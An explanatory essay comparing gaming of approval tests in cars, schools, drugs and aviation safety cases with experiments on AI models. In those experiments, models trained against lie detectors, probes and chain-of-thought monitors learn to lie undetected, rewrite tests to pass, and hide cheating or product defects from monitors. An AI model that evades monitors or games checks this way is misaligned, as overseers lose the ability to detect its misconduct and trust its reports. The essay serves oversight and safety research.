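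## What happened when other industries had to pass tests

Perez-Richet and Skreta based their model of faking on a car that lowers its emissions during a test. Volkswagen sold hundreds of thousands of such cars in the United States, and investigators later measured how much their emissions on the road differed from the test results. Similar records exist for schools, drug companies and a military aircraft programme. These industries have needed approval for decades, so researchers have had time to compare the results that earned approval with what happened afterwards.

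### Volkswagen's diesel cars

A carmaker needs a certificate from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to sell a car in the United States, and the car must stay within limits for several pollutants. The limit on nitrogen oxides (NOx), which help form smog, is particularly hard for diesel engines to meet. Yacobucci (2015), in *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"*, explains that the EPA cut that limit by more than 90% for cars from model year 2007 onwards. In the certification test, the car runs through a fixed series of speeds on a chassis dynamometer, a treadmill for cars.

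Volkswagen's software detected when a car was undergoing an emissions test. Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* quotes the EPA's notice of violation, which lists some of the signals the software used: the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. The software turned the emissions controls fully on during a test and reduced them in normal driving, when the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted NOx. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* puts the number of affected cars in the United States at about 590,000.

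Researchers with no enforcement role exposed this. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research group, had seen reports of European diesels that passed their tests but polluted far more on the road. It paid engineers at West Virginia University to fit portable instruments to three diesel cars and drive them around California. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) reported that one car emitted 15 to 35 times the NOx limit and another 5 to 20 times. It did not name the makes, but WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) later identified both as Volkswagens.

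The engineers also had results from a laboratory belonging to California's regulator, where the two cars emitted 0.022 and 0.016 grams of NOx per kilometre, well under the limit of about 0.043. The dirtier car therefore emitted roughly 30 to 70 times as much per kilometre on the road as in the laboratory. Only the laboratory test included a cold start, which normally increases NOx emissions, so that difference should have made the road results look better.

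The third car, a BMW, stayed at or below the limit on most routes. Yacobucci infers that Volkswagen could have met the standard if it had chosen to. The BMW is weaker evidence for this than he suggests, because Thompson and colleagues found that it exceeded the limit about tenfold on a hilly route. But the Volkswagens had working emissions controls, which the company weakened, possibly to improve performance or fuel economy.

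The routine checks had missed all this, even though carmakers had to retest cars already in use and the EPA tested a few dozen more each year in its own laboratory. Yacobucci concludes that only non-standard testing could have revealed the software. European regulators, who relied more on government testing before sale, also found nothing.

Earlier enforcement had not deterred Volkswagen. The EPA had been catching carmakers using such "defeat devices" since the 1970s and had accused Volkswagen in 1973. This time the company first blamed a software fault. California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* says Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators demanded an explanation. That was 16 months after the university's report, and the first affected cars were from model year 2009. Volkswagen later agreed to pay a $2.8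 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion in civil claims, on top of a multi-billion-dollar settlement. Regulators began approving repairs in 2017, so much of the improvement in air quality promised for these cars came years late.

### Fuel ratings across the whole industry

Volkswagen broke the law, but European carmakers also improved their fuel consumption ratings in ways the rules did not clearly forbid. Researchers found the effect at every large manufacturer they examined.

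In 2007 the European Union announced a limit on the average carbon dioxide emissions of each carmaker's new cars, to take full effect by 2015. No carmaker met the limit at the time, and a carmaker that changed nothing would have faced an average fine of €1,250 per car. A car's carbon dioxide emissions depend directly on how much fuel it burns, so the rule rewarded low fuel consumption on a laboratory test. Carmakers had used this test for about a decade, but until then no policy had been tied directly to its fuel figures.

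Reynaert and Sallee (2019), in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, could therefore compare the same test before and after the ratings began to matter. They obtained fuel-card records of 24 million fuel purchases by 266,000 drivers in the Netherlands. Each record gave the litres bought and the odometer reading, which they used to calculate the car's actual fuel consumption.

Cars released between 1998 and 2006 used 12% to 20% more fuel on the road than their official ratings indicated. For cars released in 2014, the gap was almost 55%. The average official rating fell from 6.2 litres per 100 kilometres in 2006 to under 4 in 2014, while actual consumption fell from 6.5 litres in 2008 to 5.9. Reynaert and Sallee estimate that about 65% of the gains measured in the laboratory after the policy began were false.

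Carmakers could use methods as simple as taping over the test car's seams, removing its side mirrors and over-inflating its tyres. They could also fit technology that worked especially well at the test speeds. The carmakers paid the outside facilities that ran the tests, an arrangement that also distorted pollution audits in a field experiment in Gujarat, India.

The main evidence of gaming is the timing. Every carmaker faced the new rule, so Reynaert and Sallee had no exempt group for comparison. But the gap grew at every brand, and it still grew when they allowed for the model, fuel type, date and distance each driver covered. Allowing for the car's age as well reduced the estimated rise by 2014 from about 41 to 34 percentage points. Most of the drivers had company cars and did not pay for their own fuel, so they may have driven less economically than other people. That could explain a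 large gap, but not a growing one unless their habits changed in the same years.

In the paper's simulations, buyers came out ahead even when they believed the false ratings, because gaming made it cheaper for carmakers to comply and the savings lowered car prices. The extra emissions harmed everyone else. An overseer who relies on customer complaints could therefore take a long time to learn that a test is being gamed.

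The EU began introducing a more realistic laboratory test in 2017. Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff (2026), in *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?*, find that it narrowed the gap between test and real-world figures, but that the gap then began to grow again. Among combustion cars, including ordinary hybrids, the gap in figures reported by German drivers peaked at around 37% under the old test. That is well below the Dutch estimate, so the size of the gap depends on who is driving. Under the new test, the gap rose from about 8% in 2018 to 14% in 2022, according to earlier ICCT studies of the same kind of reports.

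Plug-in hybrids did far worse. The official calculation assumes that people drive them on electricity much more than they do, so carmakers can benefit without cheating. Plug-in hybrids registered in 2023 emitted about five times their official value. *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim*, an analysis by the campaign group Transport & Environment, puts the figure at six times for those registered in 2024.

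The table gives the changes that Díaz and colleagues report in the average emissions of new cars between 2018 and 2023.

| New cars | Official emissions | Estimated emissions on the road |
|---|---|---|
| All | −28% | −15% |
| Excluding zero-emission cars | −16% | −1% |

Nearly all of the real improvement came from battery cars. They emit nothing from the tailpipe in the laboratory or on the road, so their makers have no gap between the two to exploit.

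Since 2021, new combustion and hybrid cars in the EU have had to carry meters that record fuel use. The European Environment Agency explains that the European Commission uses the readings to check whether official fuel-use figures match real driving. The Commission must also assess whether to adjust carmakers' results from 2030 to stop the gap between the two from growing. An adjustment would make it less profitable to game the laboratory test, but would give carmakers a reason to influence the meter readings, which they help to collect. The Next Web's *Plug-in hybrids emit six times their official rating* reports that carmakers already want the EU to cancel a related 2027 correction to the figures for plug-in hybrids.

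### School tests with and without consequences

In the 1990s several American states and cities began to reward or punish schools according to their pupils' test scores. Kentucky used its own state test. *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System* (Koretz and Barron, 1998) compared the results with those from the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test given to a sample of pupils with no consequences for their schools. Between 1992 and 1994, fourth-grade reading scores on the state test rose by about three quarters of a standard deviation, a very large gain for two years, while Kentucky's reading scores on NAEP hardly changed. In mathematics, the gains on the state test were around four times as large as those on NAEP.

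In 1996, Chicago began holding back pupils with low test scores and putting weak schools on probation. Brian Jacob's *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior* (2005) found that mathematics and reading scores then rose sharply on the test that counted, but younger pupils showed no such improvement on a state test that had no consequences. His analysis of individual questions suggested that pupils had learned skills specific to the test and were trying harder. Schools also placed more pupils in special education and spent less time on science and social studies, much as the multitask model predicts.

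Some teachers changed their pupils' test answers. In *Rotten Apples* (2003), Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt looked for classes whose scores jumped one year and fell back the next, and in which many pupils had given the same unlikely string of answers. They estimated that serious cheating by teachers or administrators occurred in at least 4% to 5% of Chicago's elementary classrooms each year. In 2002 the school district let them check the method by retesting more than 100 classes under supervision. Scores fell steeply in the classes they suspected, while classes that had made large gains but been cleared by the method kept those gains.

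Pupils did learn more in some subjects under the federal law that made every state hold schools accountable for test scores. *The Impact of No Child Left Behind on Student Achievement* (Dee and Jacob, 2011) found that by 2007 the law had raised fourth-grade mathematics scores on NAEP, a national test, by about 0.23 standard deviations. It found no improvement in fourth-grade reading. NAEP had no consequences for schools, so inflated scores on the state tests cannot easily explain the gain in mathematics.

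### Drug trials

Since 1962, companies have had to prove to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug works before selling it in the United States. The FDA traditionally asked for two convincing trials, but a company could run more. A useless drug has about a 1 in 40 chance of a statistically significant result in its favour in any one trial, so its chance of succeeding in two out of two is about 1 in 1,600. If the company runs ten independent trials and needs only two to succeed, the chance rises to about 1 in 40. That makes a false pass about 40 times as likely, though the test is still strict.

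Doctors had a much less accurate picture of the evidence than the FDA. In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (2008), Erick Turner and colleagues compared the FDA's files on 12 antidepressants with the medical journals. The FDA had judged 38 of the 74 trials positive, and journals published 37 of those. Of the other 36, journals left out 22 and presented 11 as positive. A doctor who read the journals would have believed that 94% of the trials were positive, when the FDA's figure was 51%. The published results also exaggerated the drugs' average effect by about a third, although each drug still beat a placebo when Turner and colleagues combined all its trials.

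A measure can also mislead when companies report everything. The FDA often accepts a surrogate endpoint, a measurement such as tumour size that should predict whether patients will live longer or feel better. In the 1980s it approved encainide and flecainide because they suppressed irregular heartbeats, which doctors associated with sudden death after a heart attack. The publicly funded Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial then counted deaths. Debra Echt and colleagues reported in 1991 that 63 of 755 patients on the two drugs had died, compared with 26 of 743 on a placebo, so the drugs had killed patients even though they suppressed irregular heartbeats.

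Regulators can ask companies to continue testing after approval, but the companies then have less reason to hurry. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) cites a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do further research.

Even so, the trials have kept out many drugs that do not work. After 1962 the FDA reviewed drugs it had approved earlier on evidence of safety alone. By 1984 it had found 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective. An FDA report from 2017 describes 22 drugs, vaccines and medical devices that looked promising in mid-sized trials and then failed in large ones. Fourteen were ineffective, one was unsafe and seven were both. The agency chose these cases to make a point, so they don't give a failure rate. But the companies had strong reasons to want their products to pass, and the trials still showed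 that the products failed. Random assignment to drug or placebo makes it hard to get a good result for a drug that doesn't work, particularly when neither patients nor doctors know who is taking which.

### A safety case that became paperwork

British regulators have long asked operators of hazardous equipment for safety cases, the kind of written argument that Clymer and colleagues propose for AI. An approver has to judge the argument and may have no score to check it against.

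In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had completed a safety case for the aircraft the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the safety case was full of errors and missed the danger that probably caused the crash, which was fuel reaching a very hot pipe. The people involved assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and treated the safety case as a paperwork exercise. BAE handed over its work with more than 40% of the hazards still "open" and more than 30% "unclassified", and did not tell the Ministry of Defence the full extent of this. An independent adviser also failed to do its job properly. Haddon-Cave believed that a careful safety case would have exposed the design flaw and prevented the deaths.

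Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argues in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that the format itself encourages such failures. People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to notice the evidence that it is and explain away the evidence that it isn't, which psychologists call confirmation bias. She wants engineers to try to show that the system is unsafe. She also points out that there is very little evidence on whether safety cases make systems safer.

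Defenders of safety cases reply that the remedy is to write better ones. Haddon-Cave himself wanted to keep them, but he recommended making them shorter and renaming them "risk cases" to draw attention to what could go wrong. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, in *Assurance 2.0* (2020), ask authors to search actively for reasons their argument might be wrong and to record how they dealt with each one. This answers Leveson's first objection if authors search in earnest, but a developer who wants approval could fill a document with weak objections and refute them all. Leveson's second objection is harder to answer, because an inquiry into one crash cannot show how many other safety cases were just as poor, or how many prevented an accident.

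### Comparing a rewarded measure with an unrewarded one

In most of the cases with numbers, researchers found the problem by comparing the measure that was rewarded with one that wasn't. They compared laboratory emissions with emissions on the road, and Kentucky's scores on its state test with its scores on NAEP. Turner and colleagues compared the FDA's complete files with journal articles. The Nimrod's overseers had no comparable check, and the flaw was discovered only when the aircraft caught fire.

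A gap between two measures is better evidence of gaming if it widens after the reward is introduced, as it did with European fuel ratings. A gap alone does not prove gaming, because real roads have hills and traffic, and pupils may not try very hard on a test that has no consequences for them. Showing that the gap widened requires both measurements from before the approval standard took effect. An overseer of AI who wants this evidence would have to start recording now how systems behave in ordinary use, before much depends on the results.

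The second measure also has to remain unrewarded, just as a held-out test has to stay out of the choice between models.

We cannot estimate from these cases how often companies game approval tests. Researchers could document them because a second measure existed. Without one, a company that games a test successfully looks the same as one that achieves what the test was meant to measure.

### Drug-style approval for frontier AI

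Several politicians and researchers have proposed an agency like the FDA for the most capable AI models. Carpenter and Ezell define its central feature as compulsory testing combined with the power to refuse approval, and argue that each strengthens the other. A regulator usually wants more proof than a company would gather for itself, so companies run more tests, and the regulator can insist on how they run them. A drug company also expects to submit more products, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with the regulator. The economic models of a single application omit this motive.

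But drug regulation depends on conditions that AI may not meet. A drug's molecule stays the same after approval, but a developer or customer can train an AI model further or connect it to new tools, and it is unclear when the result becomes a new product that needs its own approval. An unreleased model could also cause harm if someone stole it, whereas a failed drug on a shelf hurts no one. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether developers should also need approval for some work before release, such as a large training run.

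Drug regulators also know many of the harms to look for. They have studied liver damage for decades and can estimate its probability from large trials. Nobody can list all the serious harms frontier AI could cause, let alone estimate their probabilities. Carpenter and Ezell compare red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour, with the stress tests that financial regulators ran before the 2008 crisis. Those tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices, because people tend to test for what they have already imagined.

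The regulator must also be able to see which tests took place. Drug trials are hard to hide because they involve registered compounds, hospitals and outside statisticians. AI developers can test models privately, and their disclosures are inconsistent. This seems to be the most serious problem for an approval standard. When a regulator can refuse approval, a pass is more valuable, so developers have more reason to report selectively if the regulator can't see the failed tests. An AI regulator would need something like the FDA's files on antidepressants, which included failed trials as well as successful ones.

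Carpenter and Ezell do not think these problems rule out approval regulation. American drug law began in 1906 with the power to remove products already on sale, then added review before sale in the 1930s and proof of effectiveness in 1962, as testing methods improved. European drug regulators later raised their standards towards the American ones, contrary to the common fear that countries compete by weakening their rules. *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Carpenter, 2024), an earlier draft, adds that AI rules may be easier to reverse than rules elsewhere, so governments could try them out in stages. Both versions favour learning by experience, but the drug laws of the 1930s and 1962 followed crises, and Carpenter and Ezell concede that the worst AI accidents might leave no chance to learn from them.

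### Products that adapt to the test

Being in a trial does not change how a drug works, and a car can detect a test only if somebody programs it to. Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software to detect emissions tests, so investigators could find the code and the company could confess. If an AI model comes to recognise tests without anyone intending it, there may be no such code to find, and punishing deliberate fraud would not prevent the problem.

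The unrewarded measure might fail too. Volkswagen's software was built to recognise one test procedure, so driving the car on an ordinary road was enough to expose it. A model that has learned what tests generally look like could recognise a second test, even one its developer has never seen. Watching the model in real use would avoid this problem, provided the model couldn't tell when someone was watching.

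Real use reveals common failures much faster than rare ones. The two Volkswagens exceeded the NOx limit on every planned route, so a few days of driving would have been enough to reveal the problem. An overseer would need to observe about three million uses of an AI system without a disaster to be 95% confident that the true disaster rate was below one in a million.

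## Experiments that train models against a detector

Reynaert and Sallee could only compare fuel ratings before and after the European rule, because it applied to every carmaker. Researchers can run a cleaner test on AI models by training copies of one model with and without a detector, on tasks where they know the right answer. They then count how often each copy misbehaves and how often the detector flags it.

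### Two ways to stop setting off a detector

A model trained against a detector may improve its behaviour or learn to evade the detector. The detector stops flagging the model in both cases, so an overseer who sees only the number of flags can't tell which happened.

Suppose training gives a model 1 point for a truthful answer, 2 points for a lie the detector misses (because users like the lie better) and −1 for a lie it catches. If the detector catches a share t of lies and the model lies without regard to it, a lie earns on average

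2 × (1 − t) − 1 × t = 2 − 3t

This is less than 1 whenever t is above one third, so even a mediocre detector makes careless lying score lower than honesty. But a model that has learned which lies the detector misses earns 2 points every time, so as long as such lies exist, the highest-scoring model is deceptive.

Training against a detector may still never produce a model that evades it. Reinforcement learning strengthens answers that score well, but only if the model has tried them. If the detector misses one lie in fifty, an honest model will rarely try a lie that scores well. If it misses half of all lies, successful lies are common and training can strengthen what they have in common. The result should therefore depend on how often the detector misses and on whether the model learns honesty or evasion first.

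### A lie detector that helps to label training data

In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) based their experiment on a situation where labellers who can spot lies are expensive. A developer pays them for a few labels, trains a lie detector on those labels, and leaves the rest of the labelling to cheaper labellers who prefer a pleasing lie to the truth. When the detector flags an answer, an expensive labeller reviews it.

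The data consist of about 65,000 examples written by leading language models. Each example contains some facts, a question about them, a truthful answer and a deceptive answer. An answer counts as deceptive only if it directly contradicts the facts given, so the label doesn't depend on what a model intends.

The detector is a simple probe on activations from the middle of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. Cundy and Gleave trained it on 5% of the examples and could adjust its sensitivity. It caught around 68% of lies when it wrongly flagged about 0.1% of truthful answers, and around 91% when it wrongly flagged 1%. To catch more than 99%, it had to flag over 10% of truthful answers. False alarms cost money to review, so a developer has a reason to choose a less sensitive setting.

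A formula standing in for human labellers preferred an undetected lie to the truth 73% of the time and a detected lie to the truth about 12% of the time. (The paper gives 5% for detected lies, but its formula and rewards give 12%.) The detector's score affected the model only through these labels.

Cundy and Gleave then trained models on the labels in two ways. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) shifts the model towards the preferred answer in each existing pair. The model writes nothing itself during training, so it cannot explore. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning, lets the model explore by training it on its own answers. A second model learns to predict the labels, the main model writes eight answers to each question, and training makes the answers that the second model scores highest more likely.

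Finally, GPT-4o judged whether the trained models' answers to new questions were deceptive. Its verdicts agreed with human ones 91% of the time.

| Training | Lies the detector caught during labelling | Deceptive answers afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 22% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

With GRPO, the outcome changed abruptly as the detector's catch rate rose. When the detector caught fewer than about 70% to 75% of lies, more than 85% of the trained model's answers were deceptive, and the detector used in labelling missed nearly all of them. When it caught over 90%, the models were mostly honest. The point values suggest that the deceptive models were evading the detector. Against a detector that catches 57% of lies, lying indiscriminately earns only 0.29 points on average, far less than honesty, so a model that lies 93% of the time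 must be choosing lies that the detector misses. In a set of 60,000 deceptive answers, that detector misses about 26,000 that the model can learn from, compared with 3,000 for one that catches 95%.

Models trained with DPO gave deceptive answers less than 25% of the time at every realistic detector setting, and the rate changed gradually. The original model's rate was already 22%, so at the weaker settings DPO mainly kept bad labels from making the model worse.

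Keeping the model close to its starting version also helped. GRPO usually includes a penalty, called KL regularisation, that grows as the model's answers diverge from those of the starting version. With the 68% detector and a weak penalty, about 90% of answers were undetected lies. As Cundy and Gleave strengthened the penalty, deception fell towards zero. The penalty mattered much less with the 91% detector, and it made no significant difference with DPO. Staying near the starting version preserved honesty because that version seldom lied. The same penalty would presumably preserve deception in a model that started out deceptive.

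Training thus produced honest models when the detector caught at least nine lies in ten, when the training method didn't explore, or when a strong KL penalty kept the model close to an honest starting model. Developers of frontier models probably can't count on all of these, because modern training of reasoning models relies heavily on exploration and uses ever weaker KL penalties. Cundy and Gleave also found that when the second model had better information about the labels, the detector had to catch more lies before training produced an honest model, about 75% instead of 60% by the appendix's estimate. They expect larger models to learn a detector's blind spots from fewer examples, but their probes became slightly more accurate as models grew from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters.

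A developer can't solve this just by making the detector more sensitive, either. In a cheaper variant, nobody reviewed flagged answers, so training also penalised truthful answers that the detector wrongly flagged. Deception rose again when the detector caught 90% to 100% of lies, possibly because the false alarms revealed something about how the detector worked. These results are preliminary, and one unusually deceptive run accounts for part of the rise.

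The 93% deceptive model could still be distinguished from an honest one. Most of its answers scored just low enough to pass, but many still scored well above truthful answers. An overseer would have had reason to be suspicious after looking at the full range of scores, but not after only counting passes.

### Why accuracy before training is a poor guide

Detectors with the same accuracy can differ in how predictable their mistakes are. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, separated accuracy from predictability by training Qwen3-4B, a small model, on programming problems that it could also "pass" by rewriting the tests. Training penalised the model whenever a detector flagged it. One detector was a probe, and the other was a much larger language model that judged the answers. In most of the ten runs with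 each detector, the model still learned to cheat.

Wong and colleagues then built artificial detectors by randomly flipping some of the true labels. Those that were right 70% or 90% of the time matched or beat real detectors whose accuracy before training was at least as high. Random mistakes have no pattern for the model to learn to exploit, so its chance of being caught cheating stays roughly the same during training. Wong and colleagues estimate that, with the 90% detector, cheating earned 0.8 points on average and an honest attempt about 1.25.

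A developer could therefore truthfully report that its detector is highly accurate and almost never flags the finished model, even if the model cheats most of the time. The overseer would need to know the detector's accuracy on the finished model, which requires another way to tell when the model cheats.

Good behaviour doesn't guarantee that the detector still works. Wong and colleagues built a more specialised probe from the outputs of three runs in which the model had cheated. When they repeated those runs with the probe in place, the model never started cheating and the probe's scores stayed stable. In seven new runs, the probe also suppressed cheating, but the model's activations shifted so that the probe scored the same text 0.32 lower on a scale from 0 to 1. The ordinary probe had drifted by a similar amount, 0.24. Such a model might pass an honest inspection today but leave the overseer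 with a less sensitive detector for the next one.

One remedy is to refit the detector as the model changes. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), a study from Zurich and Tübingen, compares fixed probes with probes updated after every training step. The fixed probes soon stopped firing, but the models still complied with harmful requests. Training against the updated probes substantially reduced harmful answers. In a separate experiment on honesty, Qwen3-14B's score on a test of whether a model contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the type of probe. New probes fitted afterwards still separated honest from dishonest text almost perfectly.

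The honesty result is more convincing because the answers remained coherent. The models trained against harmfulness probes almost never refused a harmful request outright, and a large share of their answers to such requests was disrupted text, especially from one of the two models. The researchers also chose which version of each model to report by its score on the test itself. The honesty test had only 100 prompts, so this selection probably inflated the gains somewhat, though luck is unlikely to explain the largest.

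*Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025), an earlier experiment on toxic language, likewise found that retrained probes regained high accuracy and that the training method determined whether a probe remained useful. Its measurements were noisy. Toxicity is also easy to see in a model's output, so probes matter less for detecting it than for detecting deception, where the output may look fine.

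### Penalising the reasoning that a monitor flags

A monitor that reads a model's chain of thought can be very effective before anyone trains against it. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, a 2025 OpenAI study by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, used GPT-4o to monitor a training run of one of the company's most advanced models at the time. The monitor caught 95% of instances of two widespread kinds of cheating when it could read the reasoning, and 60% when it saw only the model's actions and outputs. The study then tested what happens when the monitor's verdict becomes part of the reward.

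Baker and colleagues trained a less advanced reasoning model to fix programs so that they passed a set of tests. The instructions forbade the model to change the tests, but it could still do so. The researchers counted a solution as cheating if it passed with the model's changes to the tests but failed once they undid those changes. When training did not penalize the model's reasoning, the model cheated more and more, and a monitor that had access only to the reasoning eventually caught nearly all of the cheating.

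In the other version, the model earned its reward only if the tests passed and the monitor raised no flag. This model cheated less and produced more genuine solutions throughout training. It still cheated at a significant rate, though, and by the end the monitor caught almost none of it. If an approval standard had relied on this monitor, its false-pass rate for cheating solutions would have risen from near zero to near 100%. The reduction in cheating makes the method tempting, but the developer would have lost the means of detecting the cheating that remained.

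Baker and colleagues also trained a model without penalising its reasoning and used the monitor afterwards to reject flagged solutions, allowing up to 32 attempts per problem. About a quarter of the way through training, cheating solutions from the model trained against the monitor began to get past it much more often, while the rate stayed low for the model with unpenalised reasoning. By the middle of training, however, the model with unpenalised reasoning often failed to produce any acceptable solution in 32 attempts, which is inconvenient but visible to the developer.

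The paper recommends avoiding strong training pressure on the chain of thought and accepting some loss of performance or higher running costs, which it calls a "monitorability tax". In the first part of training, the penalty improved the model without adding to the cheating, so a developer could in principle stop early. But the researchers could locate the turning point only because they had an independent measure of cheating, which a developer working on harder tasks would often lack. The experiment exaggerates how easily a model can deceive a full monitoring system, because a monitor that also saw the model's actions would have noticed edited tests.

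### A probe that failed without any pressure against it

Detectors can also lose accuracy when training never uses them. Mohammad Taufeeque and colleagues reported this in *The Obfuscation Atlas* (2026) for deception probes in models trained by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, cites their result as a mean AUC of 0.376 across four models on material outside the training domain. AUC is the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and a lower value means the probe tends to rank them in the wrong order. The standard deviation was 0.261, so some individual results were probably at or above chance.

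Jayabahu suggests that a truth probe may score below 0.5 because it tracks the answer the model is supposed to give, not because the model has learned to hide the truth. Suppose a model is given a secret number, 0 or 1, and should tell it to allies but tell rivals the opposite. The true number and the prescribed answer are always the same with allies, so researchers who fit a probe only on those conversations can't know which of the two it tracks. In conversations with rivals, the two are always opposite, so a probe that tracks the prescribed answer will be wrong about the true number nearly every time, even if the model's activations still contain it.

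Jayabahu trained Gemma 2 9B to play this game, and it lied to rivals every time. A probe fitted only on conversations with allies scored 0.006 with rivals, almost perfectly backwards. A probe fitted on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the activations still contained the true number. The second probe had about twice as many examples, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from mixing the two kinds of conversation.

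The earlier finding remains open, because Jayabahu neither disputes nor reproduces it and the game is very simple, with one-character answers and a secret stated in the prompt. An overseer who relied on the original probe would get wrong verdicts under either explanation, but the chance of repairing the probe differs. If it was detecting the prescribed answer, fitting a new probe on examples of lies might work, but an overseer has no such examples from a model that nobody has yet caught lying.

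### Training for reasoning that a monitor can use

Baker and colleagues' advice to leave the reasoning alone assumes that it will then stay informative. In 2026, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues found in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* that it may not. They trained models with 7 billion parameters on tasks with faulty grading, such as mathematics problems where certain wrong answers also earned full marks. In two of three main tasks, the monitor's accuracy fell sharply even though nothing in training penalised the reasoning. Adding a penalty for flagged reasoning lowered the monitor's accuracy in all three.

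They then added a reward for reasoning that helps to predict the model's own answer. For each answer it is

log P(answer | question, its own reasoning) − log of the average P(answer | question, reasoning) over 16 attempts

adjusted for the answer's length and capped. Suppose an answer has an 80% probability after the reasoning that preceded it, but only 20% on average after the reasoning from all 16 attempts. The difference is log 4, or about 1.4. If the reasoning could have preceded almost any of the answers, the difference is close to zero. Reasoning that looks like an honest attempt followed by an unrelated cheat therefore earns little. The reward needs no labels and no detector, and its technical name is mutual information.

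With this reward, monitor accuracy stayed high in all three tasks, even though training also penalised flags. Cheating stopped in the programming task, never became common in mathematics, and continued at a lower rate in the third task, translating mathematical statements into a formal language.

The method also reversed concealment that models had already learned. Anwar and colleagues took a programming model that had learned to get past the monitor and trained it further with the new reward and a penalty for changing its answers too much. Monitor accuracy recovered to about 79%, its level before reinforcement learning. They repeated this with a much larger model, gpt-oss-120B, which had learned from invented company documents to conceal product defects and to keep the concealment out of its reasoning. The extra training did not directly reward honesty, but the share of cases in which the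 model denied a known defect fell from 75.7% to zero, and the monitor's accuracy rose from 72.8% to 100%.

Reasoning can become less informative for ordinary commercial reasons too. When Anwar and colleagues trained gpt-oss-120B to think more briefly, the median length of its reasoning fell from 886 to 256 tokens, and a judge's rating of how fully it wrote down the necessary reasoning fell from 0.89 to 0.74. The new reward brought the rating back up to 0.86, with a median length of 598 tokens.

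Training can exploit the reward itself. Anwar and colleagues report that the reward is hard to optimise stably, and they found anecdotal signs that reasoning can come to hold information that the model can use but other readers can't. The reward's effect on evaluation awareness was unpredictable. Depending on the strength of the penalty for changing answers, the share of responses in which Qwen3-32B's reasoning mentioned a test rose from 11.8% to as much as 28.1% or fell to 7.2%. The researchers could not establish whether the model recognised tests more often or only said so more often.

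Larger training runs give more reassuring evidence about what happens when the reasoning itself is not trained against a detector. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) tracked two of the company's frontier reinforcement learning runs using 13 evaluations. A monitor's ability to predict the models' behaviour from their reasoning did not materially worsen, and it improved early on. OpenAI cautions that this is only two runs and that much larger ones might differ. The small models in Anwar and colleagues' experiments also had help finding the grading faults: hints in the prompt for the mathematics task and examples of cheating for the programming task. That help could explain part of the difference, but Baker and colleagues found grading faults in frontier runs too.

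### How far the results carry over

Most of these models have between 1 and 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest models in use have, and nobody knows how size affects the outcome. A larger model may find a detector's blind spots faster, but it may also represent deception more clearly, which would make the deception easier to detect with a probe.

The experimenters also chose flaws that let them know exactly when a model lied or cheated: contradictions of supplied facts, edited tests and faulty grading. People can build a detector for a known flaw and check whether it works. But the deception that overseers worry about most might not resemble any example in the detector's training data. The detector's catch rate could then be well below the 70% at which Cundy and Gleave's models turned deceptive, and no one would have measured that rate.

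The training pressure in these experiments also doesn't closely match that in production. Baker and colleagues withheld the whole reward whenever the monitor raised a flag, which is harsher than most pressure developers would apply on purpose. Cundy and Gleave's detector affected only the labels, but their reward deliberately favoured undetected lies. Production training lasts longer and mixes many rewards, some of which can be applied to the model's reasoning by mistake, as has happened at Anthropic and OpenAI. Developers also compare candidate models, and none of these experiments measured what happens when a developer trains several and submits the one with the fewest flags. A model that had learned to evade the detector would do as well in that comparison as an honest one.

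## What developers and outside reviewers have reported about frontier models

Baker and colleagues advised developers not to use monitors' verdicts on a model's reasoning to train it. Anthropic and OpenAI meant to follow this advice with recent models, but in 2026 both disclosed that they had accidentally failed to. In such reports, the developer decides what to publish, and there are few experimental controls because there is usually no untouched copy of the model for comparison. But the reports cover models that people use and the evidence that companies relied on when approving those models.

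### Reasoning that Anthropic's graders could read

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) assesses the risk that Claude Mythos Preview, the company's most capable model at the time, might act on its own in ways that lead to serious harm. Anthropic was using the model heavily for its own research and engineering and had released it to a small group of customers. The company judged the risk very low, though higher than for earlier models.

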